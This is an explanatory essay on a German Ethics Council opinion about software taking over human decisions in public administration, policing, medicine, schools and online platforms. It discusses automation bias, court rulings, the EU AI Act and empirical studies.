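Automation bias is the main reason why leaving the final decision to a person may achieve little. In the Council's account, officials can come to follow a system as normal practice once it has proved itself. An official who rejects a recommendation has to investigate and give reasons, perhaps to a superior or a court, while one who accepts it does not have to explain anything. Under time pressure, accepting is easier and feels safer, so the software in effect makes the decision, even though the official still signs it.

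The Council refers to empirical studies of this bias but gives no figures for how often officials follow a score. It concedes that such gradual shifts are hard to prove and asks for monitoring of systems in use. It also mentions that software can have the opposite effect, since a system that flags an unusual case can interrupt rigid routines that offices had long before they used software.

The Council's clearest example is AMAS, a system for Austria's employment service. It sorts jobseekers into groups with low, medium or high chances of finding work, and the support they are offered depends on their group. Staff may move someone to another group but have to record and justify the change. A study by the Austrian Academy of Sciences found that the system followed the aims of a restrictive budget policy. Jobseekers can therefore lose training or advice because of a forecast, even though a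 person formally decides.

In the second of the chapter's nine recommendations, the Council responds to this problem by asking authorities to examine whether officials should have to justify *following* the software's recommendation instead of departing from it. This would remove the incentive to go along with the software, though officials might soon use the same stock justification every time.

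### Children at risk and people on probation

A youth welfare office that suspects a child is in danger has to weigh the risk that the parents will hurt the child against the harm of taking the child away from the people they are attached to. The Council cites international studies in which statistical forecasts were clearly more accurate than the judgement of experienced staff, so refusing to use such tools could also harm children.

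But the results vary a good deal:

- The Netherlands tested a Californian questionnaire that uses ten items to predict neglect and ten to predict abuse. Studies found it remarkably accurate.
- Systems in New Zealand and Pennsylvania relied on faulty data, and their results were too imprecise or even discriminatory.
- In Denmark, the Gladsaxe model combined facts about parents such as unemployment, divorce and missed dental appointments. The authorities shelved it after protests.

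Some predictors, such as welfare payments or single parenthood, may reflect poverty and prejudice more than danger. A forecast also leaves out the conversation in which social workers are supposed to find out with a family what help it needs. That conversation can itself help the family cope. In recommendation 8, the Council therefore asks authorities not to let software displace these professional standards in order to save money or reduce risk.

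Swiss prison and probation services delegate part of their risk assessment to screening software, which sorts offenders into three groups. Those in group A, with a low risk of reoffending, get no further assessment. For group B, a member of staff works through a checklist, and for group C, a forensic psychologist examines all the available information. This puts human attention where the stakes are highest. But the software's classification is final for group A, so if it wrongly puts a dangerous offender there, the mistake may go unnoticed.

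### Predictive policing

Predictive policing means using forecasts to prevent crimes. German police mostly forecast where crimes are likely. After a burglary, others often follow soon and nearby, so programs such as PRECOBS mark areas at risk. Other programs assess people. Since 2017 the Federal Criminal Police Office has used RADAR-iTE to rate the danger posed by people in the militant Salafist scene. That year Hesse introduced hessenDATA, which uses software from the US company Palantir to combine police databases with telephone records, the contents of seized phones and social media. In February 2023, a month before the Council published its opinion, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the legal basis for hessenDATA unconstitutional because it set too low a threshold for using the program.

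The Council doesn't reject predictive policing as such. Better forecasts could protect victims, and much depends on how the police design and use a program. In recommendation 9, the Council asks the police to weigh the gain in safety against privacy and the risk of discrimination. It adds that a state under the rule of law cannot prevent every offence. Authorship matters here too, because people should be able to obey the law from their own insight. The Council fears that people would stop feeling responsible for living together in freedom if the state made it impossible to break the law.

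Under German law, people have rights that the state may not trade away for a larger total benefit. The Council considers weighing such rights against each other a matter for human judgement, which better forecasts would not replace. An authority can use software to estimate how likely a harm is, but it still has to decide what it may do to a person because of the estimate.

### The 99% prediction

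Judith Simon said at the press conference that even if software predicts with 99% certainty that a person will commit a crime, nobody can know whether the person in front of them is among the 1% for whom the prediction is wrong.

Suppose an authority receives 10,000 such predictions and the percentage is accurate. If it detains all of these people, it locks up about 9,900 who would have offended and about 100 who would not, and it cannot tell them apart. It also can't easily learn from its mistakes, because nobody in detention can prove the prediction wrong.

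Simon's point is correct, but it applies to judges and social workers as well as software, since they also make mistakes and usually cannot tell in which cases. If doubt about the individual case were enough to rule out a measure, authorities could hardly act at all. If each of the 10,000 predictions flagged a child as in danger, ignoring the predictions would leave about 9,900 endangered children unprotected.

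How much the 100 errors matter depends mostly on what the authority does with the prediction. An unnecessary visit from a social worker is unpleasant, but the family can explain itself and the office can correct the mistake. Detention is far worse, and someone detained for a predicted crime cannot prove that they would not have committed it. In its first recommendation for public administration, the Council likewise holds that the more deeply a decision affects a person's rights, the more the authority has to look beyond the category to the individual case. Real scores are also usually much less certain than 99%. At the 60% in the earlier invented example, 4,000 of the 10,000 predictions would be wrong.

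### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The Council asked whether automation bias creates the same problem when a person formally decides. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered a version of that question in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*.

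A lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law could leave people unprotected, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

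Such decisions remain legal where a contract requires them, a law with safeguards permits them or the person explicitly consents. The Court also did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Still, its reasoning fits public offices well. If employment advisers nearly always kept the group that AMAS suggested, their right to change it might not be enough to make the decision a human one. Police work, however, mostly falls under a separate EU directive.

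The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned predictions of whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, though the police may still use software to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. Many other systems for policing and for deciding on public benefits count as high-risk, and their providers must design them so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as policing and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

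## How far tasks may be handed over in medicine, schools and online platforms

In medicine and education, the Council sorts uses of AI by how much of a person's work the machine takes over. In narrow replacement, software does a single step, such as marking suspicious areas on an X-ray. In moderate replacement, it supports several connected steps, such as those from scan to biopsy to choice of treatment. In broad replacement, the patient or pupil deals mainly or only with the machine.

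How far a system takes over human tasks is a matter of degree, and it can change over time. The Deutscher Ethikrat gives the example of an algorithm that calculates, during an operation, the patient's risk of dying. At first it only warns the anaesthetist. A later version might itself adjust the anaesthetic, leaving the anaesthetist mostly with the work before and after the operation.

The opinion rejects only the complete replacement of doctors and teachers by AI. As AI takes over more of their work, it calls for more explanation for patients and stricter evaluation in schools. This is more permissive than Alena Buyx's rule that AI must not replace people, which, taken literally, would forbid even software that marks up X-rays.

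### When the machine is better than the doctor

Two of the nine recommendations on medicine could conflict. Under recommendation 5, all relevant patient groups must have access to an AI application if careful studies show that it is superior to conventional treatment. According to recommendation 9, completely replacing doctors endangers patients' welfare, and staff shortages do not justify it.

So far recommendations 5 and 9 mostly fit together, because the best evidence concerns AI that replaces people only in narrow tasks. In the Swedish MASAI trial, reported by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues in 2025, about 106,000 women were screened for breast cancer. Normally two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, software rated the risk first, and only the high-risk images went to two radiologists. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the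 other, and the radiologists had 44% fewer images to read. Offering this widely would be in line with recommendation 5 and would not conflict with recommendation 9.

Recommendation 9 gives two reasons for keeping doctors: replacing them would endanger patients, and patients in complex situations need a person who is responsible for their treatment. If trials showed that patients did better with an AI system and no doctor, the first reason would be false, at least for the illnesses in the trials. The second would still justify keeping a doctor who is responsible for the treatment, though not necessarily one who decides each step.

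The Council regards checking the machine's results as a duty that doctors cannot delegate. Checking helps patients only if doctors are usually right when they overrule the machine. In an invented example, software gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor overrules it in ten cases, but the software was right in seven of them. The doctor corrects three mistakes and adds seven, so only 91 patients get the right diagnosis.

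Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. This shows that adding a doctor to a good system doesn't automatically improve the result. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could have replaced the doctors, because written cases leave out the physical examination and the patient's fear.

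The Council rules out using even a superior system to propose decisions that seriously affect a patient's survival or quality of life if nobody can explain its basic workings well enough. A patient might still reasonably prefer an opaque system that saves more lives. The Council leaves it to a broad public debate to settle which areas of medicine this rule should cover.

### Losing the skill to check

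Doctors can check a machine only if they keep their own skills. Recommendation 7 asks for special training against deskilling, but the chapter gives no figures on how quickly it happens. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published some in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025).

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights polyps during a colonoscopy. From then on, doctors used it or worked without it depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop of about 6 percentage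 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

All 19 doctors were experienced, so a decline within three months is worrying. They may have got used to waiting for the software's prompt. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed in ways the researchers did not record. Even with the software, doctors at these centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Either the software made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else had changed too. A hospital that relies on doctors as a safeguard would still be wise to have them work without the software regularly and to measure how well they do.

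### Psychotherapy apps

Broad replacement already exists in psychotherapy. The apps the Council discusses are mostly chatbots that ask users how they feel and take them through exercises, usually from cognitive behavioural therapy. The replacement is narrow if a therapist assigns the exercises between sessions, but complete if someone uses the same app without ever seeing a therapist.

Mental health apps are available at any hour, including in places with few therapists, and some people tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell a person. The Council also reports the argument that a chatbot is "better than nothing", citing a 2019 paper that Buyx co-wrote. But nobody checks the quality of many apps, and it is often unclear what happens to the data. Most chatbots suggest a helpline to suicidal users but have no connection to the emergency services. Some users may believe that a human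 is answering, and others may become dependent on the app.

None of the nine recommendations names these apps. Recommendation 9 rules out staff shortages as an excuse, so if it covers therapists as well as doctors, it seems to reject the "better than nothing" argument. But an app replaces nobody when its user would otherwise get no help. The greater risk is that even an app that helps every user could give a government a reason to pay for fewer therapists. Recommendation 8 says that more use of AI must not lead to staff cuts.

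Some evidence now suggests that a chatbot can be better than nothing. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks while 104 others waited. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those with access, considerably more than among those who waited. However, the researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial did not test the chatbot without human oversight. It also did not compare Therabot with a therapist, which recommendation 5 would require before anyone could call the chatbot superior.

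### Why a vocabulary tutor passes

Recommendation 10 on education resembles recommendation 9 on medicine. It rejects replacing teachers completely, however severe the staff shortage. But its reasoning is different and harder to refute with evidence from a trial.

The Council sees the highest aim of education as forming free people who can judge for themselves and take responsibility. Pupils need facts and techniques, but they also have to relate them to their own lives, see through ideologies and deal with other people. The Council thinks they learn this largely from teachers and classmates who respond to them as persons. A robot teacher might therefore miss the aim of education even if its pupils got perfect marks, whereas a surgical robot that removed a tumour perfectly would have achieved the aim of the operation.

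The Council accepts a vocabulary tutor because it handles a small task with clear right answers and leaves the rest to the teacher. The Council's main example is Subkraki, a subtraction program for primary schools that Ute Schmid, one of the Council's advisers, worked on with Christina Zeller. A child who calculates 52 − 17 = 45 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The program is designed to recognise such a misunderstanding, work through a similar problem step by step and let the child correct the original answer.

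More ambitious tutoring systems take on core functions of a teacher. They hold subject knowledge, track what a pupil knows, choose the next exercise and talk with the pupil. Most developers now aim to support teachers. The Council cites a study at 79 primary schools of Snappet, a Dutch exercise program that reports pupils' progress to the teacher. After five months, pupils using it had better test results and were more motivated. In *Personalisation of learning* (2021), Inge Molenaar, the Council's other adviser on schools, describes six levels of automation, from a teacher working without such technology to a system that runs by itself. She argues for hybrid systems in which teachers and software share control, which fits the Council's position.

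The Council's argument is weaker as a claim about what machines can teach. The Council calls it "questionable" whether education can happen without another person, then in the next sentence calls that person indispensable. In Recommendation 7, the Council also recommends that pupils be able to use AI tools to study on their own. So it objects to a school without someone who knows the pupils and is responsible for their education, not to pupils spending an afternoon alone with a program.

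### The split over attention and emotion

Classroom analytics means collecting and automatically analysing data on how pupils and teachers behave in class. It can show teachers how often they speak to each pupil and whether they unconsciously favour some. In some Chinese schools it also covers heart rate, posture and facial expressions.

All members are sceptical about audio and video monitoring in classrooms, and they agree that analysing attention and emotions with the technology then available is not justifiable. In recommendation 11, they divide over the future:

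- Some do not completely rule out such technology, provided that the data demonstrably improve learning and that the monitoring has no unacceptable effects on the privacy and autonomy of pupils and teachers.
- Others consider the effects on privacy, autonomy and justice unacceptable in general and want a ban in schools.

In the German text, the ban covers both attention monitoring and emotion recognition. The German Ethics Council's English summary mentions only attention monitoring here, which makes the second position look narrower than it is.

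Part of the dispute is about whether emotion-recognition software works. Many systems assume that people have six basic emotions that software can read reliably from the face, but researchers dispute this. Even if the readings were accurate, a school would still have to show that pupils learn more when a teacher knows they are bored. Better studies could settle both questions.

Members could also disagree about how far a school can limit the intrusion. A school could reduce misuse by collecting data only for the class as a whole, deleting them after the lesson and keeping them from parents and authorities. These limits would do less to prevent what the Council calls chilling effects, since pupils who know that a camera is analysing their faces may behave differently whatever happens to the data. Children also can't easily refuse what their school requires.

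Members disagree most deeply over whether any benefit could outweigh the intrusion. Those who do not want a ban would weigh one against the other. Those who want a ban call the effects unacceptable "in general", so better test scores would presumably not change their minds. Elsewhere in the same chapter, the Deutscher Ethikrat takes the stricter position in the name of the whole Council, saying that such invasive data collection is incompatible with its concept of education and "must therefore be rejected". Yet a few pages earlier, the text says that useful future developments cannot be ruled out in principle. Perhaps different members drafted the two passages and nobody reconciled them.

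EU law has since decided part of the question. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or posture. The Act does not mention attention in its examples of emotions, but the European Commission (2025) deals with it in its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. Applied to schools, the rules look roughly like this:

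| Use in a school | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition software infers pupils' interest and attention from their faces | Yes, according to the Commission |
| Eye tracking shows where a pupil looks during an online exam | No, if it infers no emotions |
| A tutoring program infers frustration from the words a pupil types | No, because the words are not biometric data |
| A program records how long a pupil takes over each exercise | No |

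The ban therefore covers attention monitoring when a system treats attention as something like an emotion and infers it from physical signs. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might see attention differently. Where the ban applies, it makes no exception for systems that improve learning, so even if the better evidence that some members wanted to wait for emerged, the law would have to change before such systems could be used. Other kinds of attention monitoring are still possible, and the Council's disagreement about them remains unresolved.

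### Platforms and the missing editor

On online platforms, algorithms have almost entirely replaced the editors who used to select what people read. The Council does not call for a return to human editors, because no editorial staff could sort that much material for each user. It also sees real benefits in helping users find things quickly. It objects mainly to the criteria the algorithms use. Most platforms are funded by advertising and earn more the longer people stay, which favours posts that are sensational or make people angry.

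After Facebook changed its algorithm in 2018 to favour posts with many comments and reactions, political parties noticed that attacks spread better than factual posts. According to an internal Facebook report, a Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Teams in several countries complained that this was bad for democracy but felt unable to stop posting attacks.

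Platforms also delegate much of their moderation (deciding which posts to delete or hide) to software. Human moderators often work in poor conditions, see extremely distressing material and have only seconds for each post. Software spares them some of this but often misses irony, or the difference between using an insult and quoting it.

Human moderators and algorithms can both delete lawful posts, and the law can encourage platforms to do so. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal content. If a company risks a fine for leaving up an illegal post but no penalty for deleting a lawful one, deletion is the safer choice even when a moderator thinks a post has only a one-in-ten chance of being illegal. The Council finds this effect plausible but says it is hard to test, because researchers need the platforms' data and have to interpret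 each post in context. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the German law. It requires platforms to give reasons for deletions and handle complaints, which should make careless deletion somewhat less attractive.

The Council also acknowledges that it knows little about the wider harms of online platforms. One study found that Facebook ranked news from the opposing political side lower, while another found hardly any personalisation in Google searches about parties before the 2017 federal election. The Council still wants countermeasures because the possible damage to democracy is serious.

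A few months after the opinion, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) published a large experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They had given some Facebook and Instagram users in the United States a chronological feed for three months in 2020. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. This counts against the idea that the algorithm quickly polarises individual users. It is less informative about the Polish party's problem, because parties adapt to the feed most people see, and changing the feed for a few users would not alter that.

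In recommendation 10 on communication, the Council suggests considering a European platform under public responsibility, which would not need to keep people online for as long as possible. It would be separate from the public broadcasters, and a public foundation could run it to keep it at a distance from the state. The Council hopes it would also push private platforms to behave better. But it would still have to select and delete posts, and people might not join, since they tend to use the platforms their friends already use. Recommendation 8 is less ambitious and asks platforms to offer their content without personalised selection, an option the Digital Services Act now requires the largest ones to provide.

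### Generative AI since 2024

ChatGPT appeared too late for the Council to examine what it means for schools. In 2024, outside the Council, Judith Simon and two of its former advisers, Ulrike von Luxburg and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, wrote about generative AI in a discussion paper for the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. In *Generative KI – jenseits von Euphorie und einfachen Lösungen*, they warned against both euphoria and simple solutions.

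Generative AI makes the Council's scale harder to apply. The same chatbot can test vocabulary, explain a poem and comfort a lonely pupil, so certifying the product would not show how much of a teacher's work it replaces. The scale also does not cover a pupil who has the chatbot write an essay, because the chatbot then replaces the pupil's work, while the teacher still sets and marks the essay.
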